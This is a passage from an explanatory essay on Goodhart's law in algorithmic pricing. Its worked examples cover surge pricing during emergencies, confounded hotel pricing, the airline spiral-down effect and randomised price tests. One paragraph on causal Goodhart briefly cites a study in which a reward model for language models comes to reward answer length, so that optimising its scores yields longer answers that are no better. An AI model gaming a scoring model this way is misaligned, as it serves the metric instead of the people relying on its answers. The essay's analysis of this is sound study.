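The bad forecast costs money when the firm acts on the size of the predicted gain. If switching to the new price costs the equivalent of 2% of revenue, a gain of 4.2% justifies the switch but a gain of 0.8% doesn't. *Overcoming the winner's curse* describes companies that allocate resources across product groups by the measured impact of each group's launches, and finds that the bias can distort the allocation. A group that runs many small, noisy experiments may look more productive than one that runs a few precise ones. A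 firm that buys at its own estimates, as Zillow did with houses, loses money more directly because it overpays whenever it overestimates.

### Errors with heavy tails

So far the errors have followed a normal curve. Very large errors are much more common when the distribution has a heavy tail. Suppose a fault in the retailer's order system occasionally enters an order's six-digit reference number as the amount paid in pounds, affecting one candidate price in two hundred. A group of 2,500 buyers who spend £40 each brings in £100,000, so even the smallest six-digit number roughly doubles the group's recorded revenue. Any price with such an error therefore beats all the prices without one, even though the size of the error is unrelated to how good the price is and depends on the reference number.

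| Candidate prices tested | Winner's expected true effect, normal errors only | Winner's expected true effect, with the recording fault |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +0.84% | +0.76% |
| 50 | +1.01% | +0.78% |
| 200 | +1.23% | +0.45% |
| 1,000 | +1.45% | +0.01% |

A wider search keeps finding better prices when the errors are normal. But when the fault misrecords some orders, a search through a thousand prices almost always selects a price with a misrecorded order, and such a price is no better on average than one drawn at random.

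El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a similar result for a goal with a fixed maximum and an error that follows a power law, a common type of heavy tail. As selection on the metric becomes stricter, the expected goal first rises and then falls back to the average of all the options. For such errors, they suggest a rough limit on selection, which is no stricter than the top 14% when metric and goal have a correlation of 0.99. In the twenty-price example, the correlation is only 0.45 and the retailer picks the top 5%, yet the choice is sound because the errors are normally distributed. A high correlation in past data is therefore poor evidence that a metric is safe to optimise if nobody has looked at the largest errors.

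The formal papers use the same terms differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the power-law result strong because, among the top scorers, higher metric values go with lower goal values. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, reserve "strong" for cases where optimising the metric drives the goal to its minimum. In their weak form, the expected goal stays below its maximum however hard one optimises. In their benign form, the metric becomes less informative but the goal keeps improving. By these definitions, the twenty-price case is benign with normal errors and weak with the recording fault.

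Selection can push the goal below its unselected average only if the error depends on the goal. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the error has a heavy tail and is typically largest where the goal is lowest, so the highest scores come from the worst options. A fault that billed customers twice under some price plans could have this effect, because the plan with the most double billing would record the most revenue and lose the most trust. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the expected goal falls without limit.

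Normal errors can do harm as well if they are large and run against the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula for normal variables multiplies the metric by

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

to get the expected goal at high values of the metric, where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance. In the twenty-price example a = 1, b = 4 and c = 0, which gives 1/5. If c were −1.5, the factor would be −1/4, and a price measured at +4% would have an expected true effect of −1%. Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude this by assuming that the goal varies more than the error. Chance in a randomised trial produces no such covariance. A negative value would mean that the metric systematically leaves something out, such as the resentment a price rise causes.

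The order records can show whether a pricing error had a heavy tail. If it did, the winning price's lead will usually depend on one or two orders, such as a builder's very large purchase or a misrecorded amount, and the price will rank much lower without them. The fresh-sample test works here too, provided the fault doesn't recur under the same price.

### Why public examples are scarce

Pricing failures usually become public because somebody complains. The sellers whose stock sold for a penny an item had good reason to talk to reporters. But when a new price is expected to bring a 4.2% gain and brings only 0.8%, the business using it is still slightly better off, and outsiders have nothing to complain about. The business may not notice the shortfall either, because after launch everyone sees the new price, so no group is left on the old one for comparison, and ordinary swings in sales can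 easily hide three percentage points.

Checking also requires a very large sample. If one visitor in a hundred buys and all buyers spend the same amount, a group needs about 250,000 visitors to bring the error in its revenue down to 2%, and about four million to bring it down to 0.5%. Even with their very large samples, Vermeer and colleagues couldn't measure revenue per user or the purchase rate precisely enough in a practical time, so they had to use substitutes such as clicks and items added to the basket. Few firms will pay for a larger experiment to find out how much of an earlier result was due to chance.

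Market conditions also rarely stay still long enough for a clean test. By the time a firm investigates, its rivals have usually changed their prices and its customers have seen its new price, so luck is hard to separate from other causes. Failures large enough to make the news are unlikely to be purely regressional, because normal errors rarely cause a big loss unless the firm has staked money on the forecast. An investigator with a well-known case should expect selection on error to explain at most part of the loss, and should run the other tests even when this one is positive.

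## Testing for conditions outside the algorithm's normal range

A pricing rule that fails through extremal Goodhart has usually worked well in ordinary conditions, and it works again when those conditions return. The investigator therefore checks whether the rule served the principal in those conditions, then looks for an assumption behind it that was false when the rule failed. A rule that served the principal badly all along was a poor rule, not a case of extremal Goodhart, and if every assumption held, the failure had another cause.

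Uber's surge pricing suits this test because it rests on few assumptions. Uber expects that multiplying the standard fare will bring out more drivers and lead some riders to wait or travel another way. Surge pricing has also failed publicly several times, mostly in emergencies.

### Forty cars

Suppose 100 people in one district request a ride at the normal fare and 40 cars are available. Each 1.0 added to the fare multiplier m removes 20 requests and brings 20 cars:

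requests = 100 − 20(m − 1)

cars = 40 + 20(m − 1)

The two are equal when m is 2.5. Seventy people then get a ride, thirty more than at the normal fare.

The likely metric is the completion rate, the share of requests that end in a trip. *The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing* (Hall, Kendrick and Nosko) treats a steady completion rate and short waits as the signs that the algorithm is working. In the example, the rate rises from 40% to 100%, and Uber gains thirty trips.

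Now suppose a police cordon keeps other cars out, and people are so anxious to leave that each increase of 1 in the multiplier removes only 10 requests. The district has 40 cars at any fare, so requests match cars when 100 − 10(m − 1) = 40, at a multiplier of 7. The completion rate again rises from 40% to 100%, but only because 60 people give up on getting a ride. Uber still carries 40 people, as at the normal fare, and they pay a total of 280 normal fares instead of 40.

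| Conditions | Requests removed per step | Cars added per step | Multiplier at balance | Rides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | 20 | 20 | 2.5 | 70 |
| Riders have few alternatives | 10 | 20 | 3 | 80 |
| Cordon | 20 | 0 | 4 | 40 |
| Cordon, and riders have few alternatives | 10 | 0 | 7 | 40 |

The lack of alternatives alone adds 0.5 to the multiplier and the cordon alone adds 1.5, but together they add 4.5. When no more cars can come, supply and demand balance only if enough riders give up, and riders without alternatives give up slowly as the price rises.

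### A simple model or a changed regime

The cordon is a change of regime. Even a perfect record of how drivers respond on ordinary evenings would not help, because the cordon prevents them from responding.

An oversimplified model can lead to the same multiplier. Suppose there are 200 requests for 40 cars on the night of a festival, and the program has never charged more than double the fare. If it extends its usual supply and demand lines, it predicts that supply will equal demand at 5 times the fare, with 120 rides. But the town has only 80 drivers, and all of them are already working at a multiplier of 3. At 5 times the fare, 40 of the 120 requests go unanswered, and requests don't fall to 80 until the multiplier reaches 7. The limit on drivers existed before the festival, so data from a few earlier nights of high fares would have revealed it.

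An investigator can tell the two forms apart by checking how the rule performed on another occasion when demand was about as high but the event was absent. If the rule failed then too, the model was too simple. If it worked, the event changed the regime.

Manheim and Garrabrant also count a measurement that goes wrong in one region as a change of regime. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. A ride-hailing company would have the same problem if frightened riders sent, cancelled and re-sent their requests, and the program counted far more people than wanted to travel.

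### Surge pricing on an ordinary busy night

Surge pricing does well on the first part of the test. Hall and colleagues examined 21 March 2015, when Ariana Grande played a sold-out concert at Madison Square Garden. After the concert, up to four times as many people as usual opened the Uber app near the venue. During a 75-minute period, Uber applied surge pricing for 35 minutes and never charged more than 1.8 times the normal fare. The number of drivers in the area rose to as much as twice its earlier level, the completion rate didn't change, and the average wait was 2.6 minutes.

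Although the evidence is weaker than it looks, the rule did what Uber wanted that night. Hall and Kendrick worked for Uber, which gave Nosko access to its data but didn't pay him. The three also say they can't claim that the surge drew the extra drivers, since drivers may have known when the concert would end.

### The Sydney siege

On 15 December 2014, a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney. CNN Money reported that Uber fares rose to four times their earlier level as people hurried to leave the business district, and The New Republic (2014) reported a minimum fare of $100. Uber Sydney first defended the fares on Twitter as a way to bring in drivers, but soon made rides out of the district free and promised refunds.

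In *An Apology*, Curran (2014) wrote on Uber's behalf that surge pricing had started automatically and that failing to stop it at once was "the wrong decision". She wrote that Uber refunded all the higher fares in full, whereas CNN Money had reported refunds of up to A$200.

Curran wrote that Uber's priority had been to get people out safely, but a statement the company made before the siege is better evidence of its goal. CNN Money reported that in July 2014 Uber said it would cap fares during disasters and emergencies in the United States. Uber had therefore already accepted, for at least one country, that unlimited surges in an emergency didn't serve its interests.

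The most doubtful assumption is that drivers will come if the fare is high enough. The New Republic, defending the surge, argued that drivers should be paid more because an attack makes many of them afraid to go out. But if fear keeps most of them away at any fare, the siege resembles the cordon. Curran gives no figures for how many drivers came.

Uber's later arrangement separated the two things a surge does, because riders paid nothing while drivers still received higher rates. In the ordinary version of the forty-car example, Uber could charge riders the normal fare and pay drivers 2.5 times as much. Seventy cars would come for 100 requests, and Uber would spend the equivalent of 105 normal fares on the difference (ignoring its commission). Riders don't have to pay high fares to attract drivers, but someone has to pay the drivers' higher rates, and thirty people would still go without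 a ride.

### The London Bridge attack

On 3 June 2017, three men drove a van into pedestrians on London Bridge and then attacked people around Borough Market with knives. Bertini and Koenigsberg write in *The Pitfalls of Pricing Algorithms* that the first emergency call came at 10:07 pm and that surge fares continued for 43 minutes after it. Snopes reports that police posted a first warning on Twitter at 10:28, ambulance planners told people to avoid the area at 10:37, and Uber suspended surge pricing nearby at 10:50. Uber had suspended it across central London by 11:40, according to IBTimes UK's *'Lower than low'*, though some riders said this took about two hours.

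*Uber Criticized for Surge Pricing During London Attack* (John, 2017) reproduces a post in which a rider complained of a 2.1 multiplier. Bertini and Koenigsberg write that rates jumped by more than 200%, which would mean more than triple the normal fare. A multiplier of 2.1 is a rise of 110%, so they may have meant that fares were more than 200% of normal. In *London Bridge Attack* (2017), Elvidge, as head of Uber in London, announced that rides from around the affected area would be free. Uber told Snopes that it had made the refunds on 4 June.

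A multiplier of 2.1 isn't extreme, since Uber had charged 2.7 times the normal fare in New York on the New Year's Eve before the Grande concert. But conditions in London were extreme. The Independent's *London terror attack* reports that Underground stations had temporarily shut, so some riders had lost their usual alternative, and many were trying to get away from danger.

The surge quite possibly balanced requests and cars that night, but the assumption that riders would accept a higher fare as the price of a convenience clearly failed. This was a change of regime because the gap between the metric and the goal now included the anger of people who felt that Uber was profiting from an attack. An investigator who looked only at completion rates and waiting times could have missed the failure.

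### The Sydney rail outage

On 8 March 2023 a fault in the digital radio system stopped every train in Sydney for 90 minutes, just before the afternoon peak. The New Daily (2023) reports that this stranded 250,000 commuters and that the buses quickly filled. Uber's surge pricing started automatically at about 2:45 pm, and the company capped it at 3:45 pm.

One person reported a fare of $216 for a trip that usually cost $20, or 10.8 times as much. Others reported paying up to $500 for trips that usually cost about $40, or 12.5 times as much. These ratios may overstate the surge multiplier because Uber also charges for time, so heavy traffic would have raised the fare even without a surge.

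The main assumption that failed in Sydney that afternoon was that riders could travel another way. The trains had stopped and the buses were full. Although no cordon kept drivers out, demand may also have exceeded what the city's drivers could meet, as on the festival night. If so, the outage combined both forms of extremal failure.

Uber's response fits this diagnosis. It lowered and capped the surge but didn't switch it off, because it still wanted to attract drivers. It also messaged drivers about the demand and promised to refund, within 48 hours, anything riders had paid above the cap at any point during the outage. In the statement 10 Play published, Uber said nobody had told it about the outage until well after it began.

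The state government and Uber then agreed to set up a direct line between Uber and the state's transport control centre. Under the agreement, described in the NSW Government's *The Minns Labor Government and Uber reach Australian first agreement*, Uber limits surge pricing during disruptions until other public transport is in place and demand falls.

In January 2025 a rail dispute and storms disrupted Sydney's trains again. Countryman reported that Uber fares doubled while the cap was in force. This was much less than the tenfold increases of 2023, but the disruptions differed, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the cap.

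### Air fares after a rail crash

Airlines use a different rule but have a similar problem. They divide a flight's seats among several fares, and once the cheap seats are gone, the next customer sees a higher fare. Former airline executive Chris Amenechi said in TRT World's *How airlines manage increased prices during times of disasters*, "The system doesn't know it's a disaster". Someone at the airline has to override it.

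In January 2026 a train crash at Adamuz, in southern Spain, closed a high-speed line. Air fares between Madrid and the cities of Seville and Málaga climbed to around €400 the next day, according to Diario de Mallorca's *Consumo prepara límites a los precios dinámicos tras el encarecimiento del transporte* (2026). The day after that, the airline Iberia capped its fares on both routes at €99. It also put larger aircraft on the Seville route, adding 6,316 seats by the end of the week, an increase of 57%.

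On an ordinary day, people rushing for the last seats probably value flexibility and can pay for it, but after the crash they were largely train passengers who could no longer travel by train. Supply also worked differently than it does for Uber, which has to persuade independent drivers to come. Iberia could assign a bigger plane, and it did so while charging about a quarter of the peak fare. Its managers may still have learned of the shortage from the high fares, but Iberia didn't need those fares to pay for the extra seats.

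An investigator should check that an extreme price came from the program under examination. During the 2023 wildfire evacuation of Yellowknife, in northern Canada, people posted fares of C$4,500 for flights to Calgary. Air Canada told TRT World that these were combined fares from booking websites, some for journeys of up to 21 hours with several stops on other airlines. Its own flights for the following Tuesday started at C$303.

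The Spanish government tried to define the normal range in law with a decree in February 2026. During an emergency, ministers could cap a price at its highest level in the previous 30 days, or at 50% above the average for that period if that was lower. El País's *El Gobierno aprueba un mecanismo legal para topar los precios del transporte* (2026) gives the example of a service with an average price of €200 and a peak of €1,000, which would be capped at €300.

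In the forty-car example, suppose the average multiplier over the month was 1, so the cap is at most 1.5. On an ordinary evening, a multiplier of 1.5 brings 50 cars for 90 requests, which means twenty fewer rides than at 2.5, where supply and demand balance. Behind the cordon, the cap doesn't reduce the number of rides, because 40 cars carry 40 people at any fare. The decree allowed for part of this difference by permitting increases needed to bring in new supply, provided the company's margin didn't grow.

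Parliament rejected the decree that same month (Zahinos González, 2026, *El Gobierno quiere impedir que se disparen los precios durante las emergencias*). The government prepared a new one after a second rail accident, in Toledo province in late October, and higher fares on alternatives to the train. The limits had returned by 4 November, according to *Lo dice el BOE* (2026) by ADSLZone, which expects them to affect Uber as well. The next day the consumer group FACUA complained of inflated air fares from Seville and Málaga to Madrid, citing 279 flights by five airlines (Limones, 2026, *FACUA denuncia precios inflados en los vuelos que conectan Sevilla y Málaga*).

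### The case for keeping a surge

Switching surge pricing off also causes problems. At 1:24 am on 1 January 2015, a technical fault disabled it across New York City for 26 minutes. Because the fault had nothing to do with demand, Hall and colleagues could observe the effect of a sudden drop in fares, from 2.7 times the normal level to the normal level, on one of Uber's busiest nights. The first riders took all the available cars, waits grew longer, and the completion rate dropped steeply.

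It isn't clear how far the share of requests fulfilled dropped. Hall, Kendrick and Nosko say in their abstract that unfulfilled requests rose to 25% and estimated waits to 8 minutes, but in the body of the paper they say that most riders were left without a ride. The same fault stopped Uber from recording how many drivers were working, so the suggestion that drivers went home is only a plausible guess.

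Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl (2017), in *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase*, explain how a shortage of cars can make itself worse. When requests use up nearly all the idle cars, the app still sends the nearest free one, even if it is far away. The long drive to the passenger leaves fewer cars free for everyone else, so the next pick-up takes even longer. Drivers also earn less per hour, and some stop working. Castillo and colleagues call this a wild goose chase.

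For example, suppose each trip takes 15 minutes. With a three-minute pick-up, a car completes a trip every 18 minutes, and 40 cars carry about 133 passengers an hour. If pick-ups take 15 minutes, the same cars carry only 80. The earlier forty-car example leaves out pick-up time. If the normal fare caused a wild goose chase, a higher fare could increase the number of rides without attracting any new drivers. The effect would probably be small inside a cordon of a few streets, where every pick-up is short, but it could be large in a city without trains.

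Castillo and colleagues tested the theory on Uber's data from Manhattan. Surge pricing prevented wild goose chases for most of the day, but the conditions for them arose fairly regularly at quiet hours and in areas with few cars. When those conditions arose, cancellations and waiting times jumped. In the model fitted to these data, profits and general welfare fall sharply once the price drops below a threshold, but change gradually above it.

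This supports Uber's 2023 decision to cap the surge rather than abolish it. It gives much less support to a multiplier of 7, because most of the benefit comes from passing the threshold. The threshold in an emergency is unknown, but it is presumably higher than on a normal afternoon.

The app can also prevent a wild goose chase by rationing rides, or by refusing to send a car beyond a set distance and letting passengers queue. Castillo and colleagues object that rationing makes the service unreliable and that queuing passengers don't know how long they'll wait. *Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing*, a later version of the study, also found that surge pricing worked better than adjustments to the matching algorithm. These are good objections to an everyday policy, but for one hour of an emergency, a queue may do less damage to a company than a $216 fare.

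Neither study looked at an emergency. On New Year's Eve, drivers could reach the riders, and many riders could stay at the party for another hour. Drivers could also plan for the night, and Hall and colleagues chose the concert as a comparison partly because drivers could predict that surge too. Drivers can't plan for a siege, so they have to hear about the surge and decide to come while it lasts. The London surge lasted about forty minutes after the first call.

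Hall and colleagues also say surge pricing gives rides to the people who value them most, because those with good alternatives drop out. This works less well when everyone wants to leave, because whether a person will pay seven times the fare then depends more on income, as The New Republic conceded in an article defending Uber. The same article said the extra profit was probably not worth the damage to the company's reputation. Protecting that reputation is part of the company's goal, but neither study measured the damage.

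### Whether an outside event counts

Most definitions of extremal Goodhart make optimisation responsible for reaching the extreme. Manheim and Garrabrant attribute it to selection pressure, *Embedded Agency* attributes it to "optimizing too hard", and *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* describes regressional and extremal Goodhart as "over-optimization mistakes". The heater shop's untried price of £50 fits these descriptions because the program's own search led it there. On a strict reading, the Sydney siege doesn't fit, because Uber's algorithm didn't cause the hostage-taking or the train stoppage.

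The strict reading leaves out the program's role in raising the fare when the gunman increased demand for rides. A useful test is whether the metric and the goal would still have diverged if the program had kept its ordinary price during the same event. If so, the event alone is responsible and there is no Goodhart effect.

If the heater shop had kept its price fixed at £30 during the gas failure, it would have sold out by noon, taken record revenue and turned away a crowd of angry customers. Revenue would have risen while goodwill fell, even without any optimisation. But at £150, customers resented a price that the program had chosen in order to raise revenue. The Sydney siege passes the test for the same reason. At the normal fare, some people would have waited longer and some might not have found a car, but Uber wouldn't have asked anyone to pay four times as much to leave. Event-driven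 cases therefore count as long as the program's response caused harm beyond that of the event itself.

Some unpopular peak prices are not extremal failures. In January 2026, judges of India's Supreme Court complained that air fares soared at "every festival", with fares to some cities nearly three times their normal level, according to The Tribune's *Why no check on airfares has SC concerned*. Festivals recur regularly and the airlines' systems use historical data, so these peaks lie within the range the systems already cover. Passengers may have good reason to complain, but the airlines probably got what they wanted. Sudden disruptions are better candidates for extremal failure. India's government generally leaves fares to the market, but it has imposed temporary caps after events such as the disruption of flights by the airline IndiGo, according to Mint's *Flight ticket prices*.

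The investigator should also find out why cars or seats were scarce. A shortage caused by an accident or an attack points to an extremal failure, but drivers can also create a shortage by logging off together, in which case the failure may be adversarial.

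## Testing for price changes that break the link between revenue and value

In causal Goodhart, a pricing program fails because its own prices change the link between revenue and value. This can happen in ordinary conditions, with accurate sales figures and no run of luck. To test for it, the investigator checks whether the relationship the program relied on still holds when prices are set at random. This exposes a program that has misread old records, or one that has been learning from sales shaped by its own decisions. The test can miss customers who leave gradually over several months, because most price tests end sooner.

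### Higher prices that seem to fill a hotel

A hotel charges $100 on quiet nights and sells 40 rooms. When there is a conference in town it charges $200 and sells 90. A program that sees only prices and rooms sold fits the line

rooms = 0.5 × price − 10

and predicts that every extra $10 will sell five more rooms. It therefore charges $200, the highest price in its records, every night.

The conference both filled the hotel and led the manager to raise the price. On a quiet night, true demand is 80 − 0.4 × price, so the hotel sells nothing at $200. If busy-night demand is 170 − 0.4 × price, the manager's prices were about right, since revenue peaks at $100 on a quiet night and at $212.50 on a busy one. In a week with five quiet nights and two busy ones, the manager took in $56,000, while the program takes in $36,000.

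Statisticians call this confounding. A third factor, the kind of night, drives both the price and the sales. The correlation in the records was real, and it was useful to anyone who only used it to predict how busy a night would be. A housekeeper who called in extra cleaners whenever the price was $200 would have had the right number. But the price indicated a busy night only because the manager set it by looking at the calendar, so it stops indicating one once the program sets $200 by itself.

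More data of the same kind would not have helped, because ten years of the manager's records would give the same upward line, only more precisely. The failure isn't extremal either, because the hotel had often charged $200 and often had quiet nights.

Some researchers distinguish causal from regressional Goodhart less sharply. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of the models that score language models' answers during training, describes causal Goodhart as a generalisation of the regressional kind. For example, informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a scoring model may come to reward length, and selecting on its scores yields longer answers that are no better. The paper predicts that the two varieties will look alike in its experiments. In pricing, an investigator can usually tell them apart by taking a fresh sample, in which a lucky result fades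 but the manager's nights would show the same upward line.

### Pricing from old records

Bertsimas and Kallus (2016), in *The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational-Data-Driven Optimization*, separate two quantities that the hotel's program treated as one. The first is average sales on the days when the price happened to be z. The second is what average sales would be if the firm set the price to z whatever the day was like. They call the difference the confounding error:

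E(z) = (average sales when the price was z) − (average sales if the firm sets z)

In the hotel's records, sales at $200 average 90 rooms. If the hotel charged $200 every night, it would average about 26, so the error is about 64 rooms. If the hotel set prices at random, price would be unrelated to the kind of night and the error would be zero.

Their main example shows that old records may not identify the best price. A university shop buys hooded sweatshirts for $19 each and has sold them at two prices, averaging 10/9 a day at $20 and 1/9 a day at $28. Two consultants, Alice and Bob, each build a model of demand that fits these records perfectly. Alice's model gives a daily profit of $1.11 at $20 and $1.00 at $28. Bob's gives $1.07 and $1.36, so he recommends $28.

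Whether Alice or Bob is right depends on how the shop chose its prices, which the price and sales data alone can't show. If it chose them at random, Alice is right. But suppose the records also show which days had a major home game, and that the shop charged the low price of $20 on five game days out of six. Fans would have bought more sweatshirts on those days anyway, so the records make the low price look better than it is. In that case, only Bob's model fits, provided nothing else affected both price and demand.

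Ignoring such a factor can eliminate all profit. In a simulation by Bertsimas and Kallus, past managers had set prices partly by following a hidden shift in what customers would accept. The best fixed price is 2.5, which earns 31.25. A program that fits past sales to past prices chooses 4.33, where its fitted curve predicts a profit of about 64 but the true profit is zero.

Bertsimas and Kallus also explain why firms often get away with this. A program needs only a good price, and a wrong demand curve can still lead to one. Suppose true demand falls in a straight line, and the hidden changes in demand and the past prices follow a joint normal distribution in which high demand never tends to go with high prices. The naive price then earns at least

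1 − (average sales / market size)²

of the best possible profit, where market size is the highest average demand at any price above cost. If average sales are 30% of the market, the firm keeps at least 91%. This can describe a shop that advertises and discounts at the same time, because its low prices coincide with high demand. It doesn't describe hotels and airlines, which charge more when demand is high. For them, the paper offers only a weaker guarantee, and that one disappears once the confounding error reaches about 17% of the market. The hotel's error at $200 is about 61%, if a room costs nothing to supply.

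To see how much this matters in practice, the two authors examined records from an online car-loan lender, where the interest rate is the price and each applicant accepts or refuses it. The lender had set rates using credit information and other criteria that probably also affected applicants' decisions. In 13 of 16 customer segments, the rate chosen by fitting a flexible curve to past rates and acceptances earned significantly less than the best rate. The same was true in nine segments for a simpler curve, and in only two for a method that adjusted for the applicant's credit score, the loan amount and other recorded details. On average, this last method recovered 70% of the profit lost by the flexible curve and 36% of that lost by the simpler one.

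These estimates come from old records, since nobody charged the recommended rates to new borrowers. They assume that the records include everything that influenced both the quoted rate and the applicant's answer. This is plausible for a lender that quotes rates by formula, but much less plausible for a hotel whose manager set prices by instinct.

Learning from old records seems to be a large part of the problem. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2020) tested two kinds of learning algorithm on a simple decision problem. The off-policy method, which can learn from choices made under a different rule, learned the misleading correlation, while the on-policy method, which learns from the results of its current rule, did not. *On the strength of goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi) shows more generally that learning from data without taking their causal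 structure into account can make the metric diverge from the goal. Airlines found that a program isn't safe even when it sets the prices itself and learns from what happens, although Ashton's result might suggest that it would be.

### The spiral-down effect

Airlines hold back some seats for people who will pay more, so that cheap tickets don't fill the plane. The number of seats held back is called the protection level. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) studies how wrong assumptions about customers can make protection levels, full-fare sales and revenue fall together.

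Suppose an airline sells tickets for a 100-seat plane at a low fare of $70 and a full fare of $100. On average 100 people want to fly, and all of them would pay $100 if they had to, but they buy the $70 ticket when one is available. The airline would do best to sell only $100 tickets and take $10,000.

Its system assumes instead that full-fare and low-fare customers are separate groups. Following a standard rule (Littlewood's), it holds back a seat if the chance of selling it at $100 is at least 70%, because a guaranteed $70 is worth as much as a 70% chance of $100. With a forecast of 70 full-fare customers and the usual random variation, it holds back about 66 seats.

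1. The airline starts by protecting 70 seats, so it sells 30 at the low fare.
2. The other 70 customers find the cheap tickets gone and pay full fare.
3. The system records full-fare demand of 70 and protects 66 seats on the next flight.
4. Four more people now get a cheap ticket, so only 66 pay full fare, and the system lowers its forecast again.

| Flight | Seats protected | Sold at $70 | Sold at $100 | Revenue |
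|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 30 | 70 | $9,100 |
| 2 | 66 | 34 | 66 | $8,980 |
| 3 | 62 | 38 | 62 | $8,860 |
| 4 | 58 | 42 | 58 | $8,740 |

The figures assume that each flight has average demand and that the system uses data only from the previous flight. The process ends with every seat sold at $70, for a total of $7,000. The airline counts correctly throughout. On the first flight, 70 people paid full fare, but that number depended on how many cheap tickets the airline had offered, and the system treated it as if it depended only on the customers.

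In a conference paper with the same title, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) give an example with a more varied set of passengers: about 50 will buy only the low fare, 50 will take either, and 50 will buy only the full fare. The best protection level for the 100-seat plane is 95. A manager who wrongly believes in two separate groups of 75 would choose 70, which is a modest mistake. But if the system starts at 100 and keeps adjusting the level to observed full-fare sales, the level sinks over many flights to its worst possible value. Keeping the manager's mistaken level of 70 earns the equivalent of about 91 full fares per flight, while repeatedly updating the level from sales data eventually earns only about 70.

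In *Airline Revenue Management*, a 2008 lecture at MIT, Belobaba explained that older revenue management systems worked tolerably well because cheap tickets came with conditions, such as a Saturday-night stay, that business travellers wouldn't accept. These conditions mostly kept business travellers separate from other customers. After 2000, low-cost airlines sold cheap tickets with few conditions, and the established carriers matched them. Forecasts still relied on past bookings in each fare class, so every business traveller who bought a cheap ticket lowered the forecast for expensive ones.

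Belobaba reported simulations in which removing the conditions cut revenue by as much as 45% under the traditional systems. That figure overstates the loss from the spiral, because an airline that can no longer keep business travellers out of the cheap fares would lose some revenue even with a perfect forecast. The revenue recovered by a repair is a better indication of what the forecasting error cost. Belobaba described repairs that forecast separately for people who buy whatever is cheapest and reduce the value the system puts on a cheap ticket to allow for the full-fare sale it may displace. Together with better control of connecting traffic, these repairs raised simulated revenue by 3% to 4%.

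An investigator can check for the spiral by looking at the order of events. In a spiral, full-fare sales should fall after the airline releases more cheap seats, while planes get fuller and revenue per passenger drops. If full-fare sales fell first, because of a recession for example, the system was responding to falling demand.

### Feedback that fades

A feedback loop between a program's output and its data doesn't always make errors grow out of control. Zillow, an American property website, publishes an estimated value, called the Zestimate, for about 104 million homes. Sellers look at it when they set an asking price. Zillow uses asking prices and sale prices to update its estimates, including those for similar homes nearby, so an error could in principle spread from one home's estimate to another's.

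Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, measured how Zillow's home value estimates affect asking and sale prices in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh. They used three occasions in 2019 when Zillow changed its algorithm, which moved the estimates abruptly while the houses stayed the same. This avoided confounding from features such as a renovated kitchen, which raises both the estimate and the asking price. A 1% higher estimate raised the asking price by 0.733%. With the asking price held constant, a 1% higher estimate raised the sale price by 0.081%.

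Both effects are smaller than one, so an error shrinks with each round. Suppose Zillow overestimates a house by 10% and, pessimistically, the whole effect on the asking price passes into the estimate for the next house. The error falls to 7.3% after one round, 5.4% after two and 2.1% after five. It should actually fall faster, because Zillow averages over several comparable homes. Fu and colleagues tested this using the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, which happened to push prices up in some postal districts and down in others. The gaps between the districts closed within months.

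The airline's loop differs in strength and in direction. Each extra cheap ticket removes one full-fare sale, so the error doesn't shrink from one round to the next, and the protection rule takes off a few more seats every time. In general, if an error e becomes k × e + b after one round, with k between 0 and 1, it settles at b / (1 − k). A one-off error has b = 0 and dies out, but with k = 0.733, a bias of 1% added in every round would settle at about 3.7%. The Zillow study is therefore reassuring about accidents and random disturbances, but less so about an algorithm that errs in the same direction every time.

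Zillow was trying to predict prices accurately with its published estimate, not to push any number up, so the estimate isn't a Goodhart effect. The stakes were different in Zillow's home-buying business, which spent money based on its estimates.

### Setting the price at random

The hotel can run the test by tossing a coin each afternoon to choose between $100 and $200. At $100, it sells 40 rooms on quiet nights and 130 on busy ones, if it has that many. At $200, it sells none on quiet nights and 90 on busy ones. Over weeks with the usual mix of nights, that averages about 66 rooms at the low price and 26 at the high one. A $100 higher price went with 50 more rooms sold in the old records, but goes with 40 fewer when prices are random. The relationship the program relied on no longer holds, so the failure is causal.

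Random prices correct the estimated demand curve, but the hotel still needs its calendar to set prices for different kinds of night. If it charged the single best price every night, about $132, it would take in $48,900 a week, which is more than the program's $36,000 but less than the manager's $56,000.

The airline should randomise whether cheap tickets are on sale. Belobaba points out that an airline sees how many people will pay a higher fare only when it has closed the lower one. In the 100-passenger example, closing the $70 fare on a few randomly chosen flights would produce about 100 full-fare sales on each, when the system had forecast 58 or 62. An airline that randomised the fare level but let its system set the number of cheap seats wouldn't discover this error.

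Price trials can mislead when customers can move between the prices being tested. MacKay, Svartbäck and Ekholm (2023), in *Dynamic Pricing, Intertemporal Spillovers, and Efficiency*, studied a Nordic restaurant chain that replaced its flat delivery fee of €5.90 with one that an algorithm updated every ten minutes. At a given fee, customers placed more orders than expected when the fee had been higher five minutes earlier, which suggests that some had been waiting for it to drop. The share of orders placed at weekends also fell by more than three percentage points.

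Suppose the chain had tested a discount by switching it on and off every ten minutes. If each period normally brings 100 orders and the discount only moves ten orders from the period without it to the period with it, the chain sees 110 orders with the discount and 90 without. It would conclude that the discount added 20 orders, although the total is still 200. Randomising by restaurant avoids most of this error, because few people will drive to another town for a lower delivery fee.

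Customers' reactions to prices can also benefit a firm. MacKay and colleagues estimate that the chain's variable costs fell by 3% because orders moved to quieter hours, and that the same price changes would have raised costs by 3% if customers hadn't shifted. The number of orders also rose. Two of the three authors work for Priceff, the pricing company that supplied the data. The old relationship between price and orders changed, but the change didn't work against the chain's goal.

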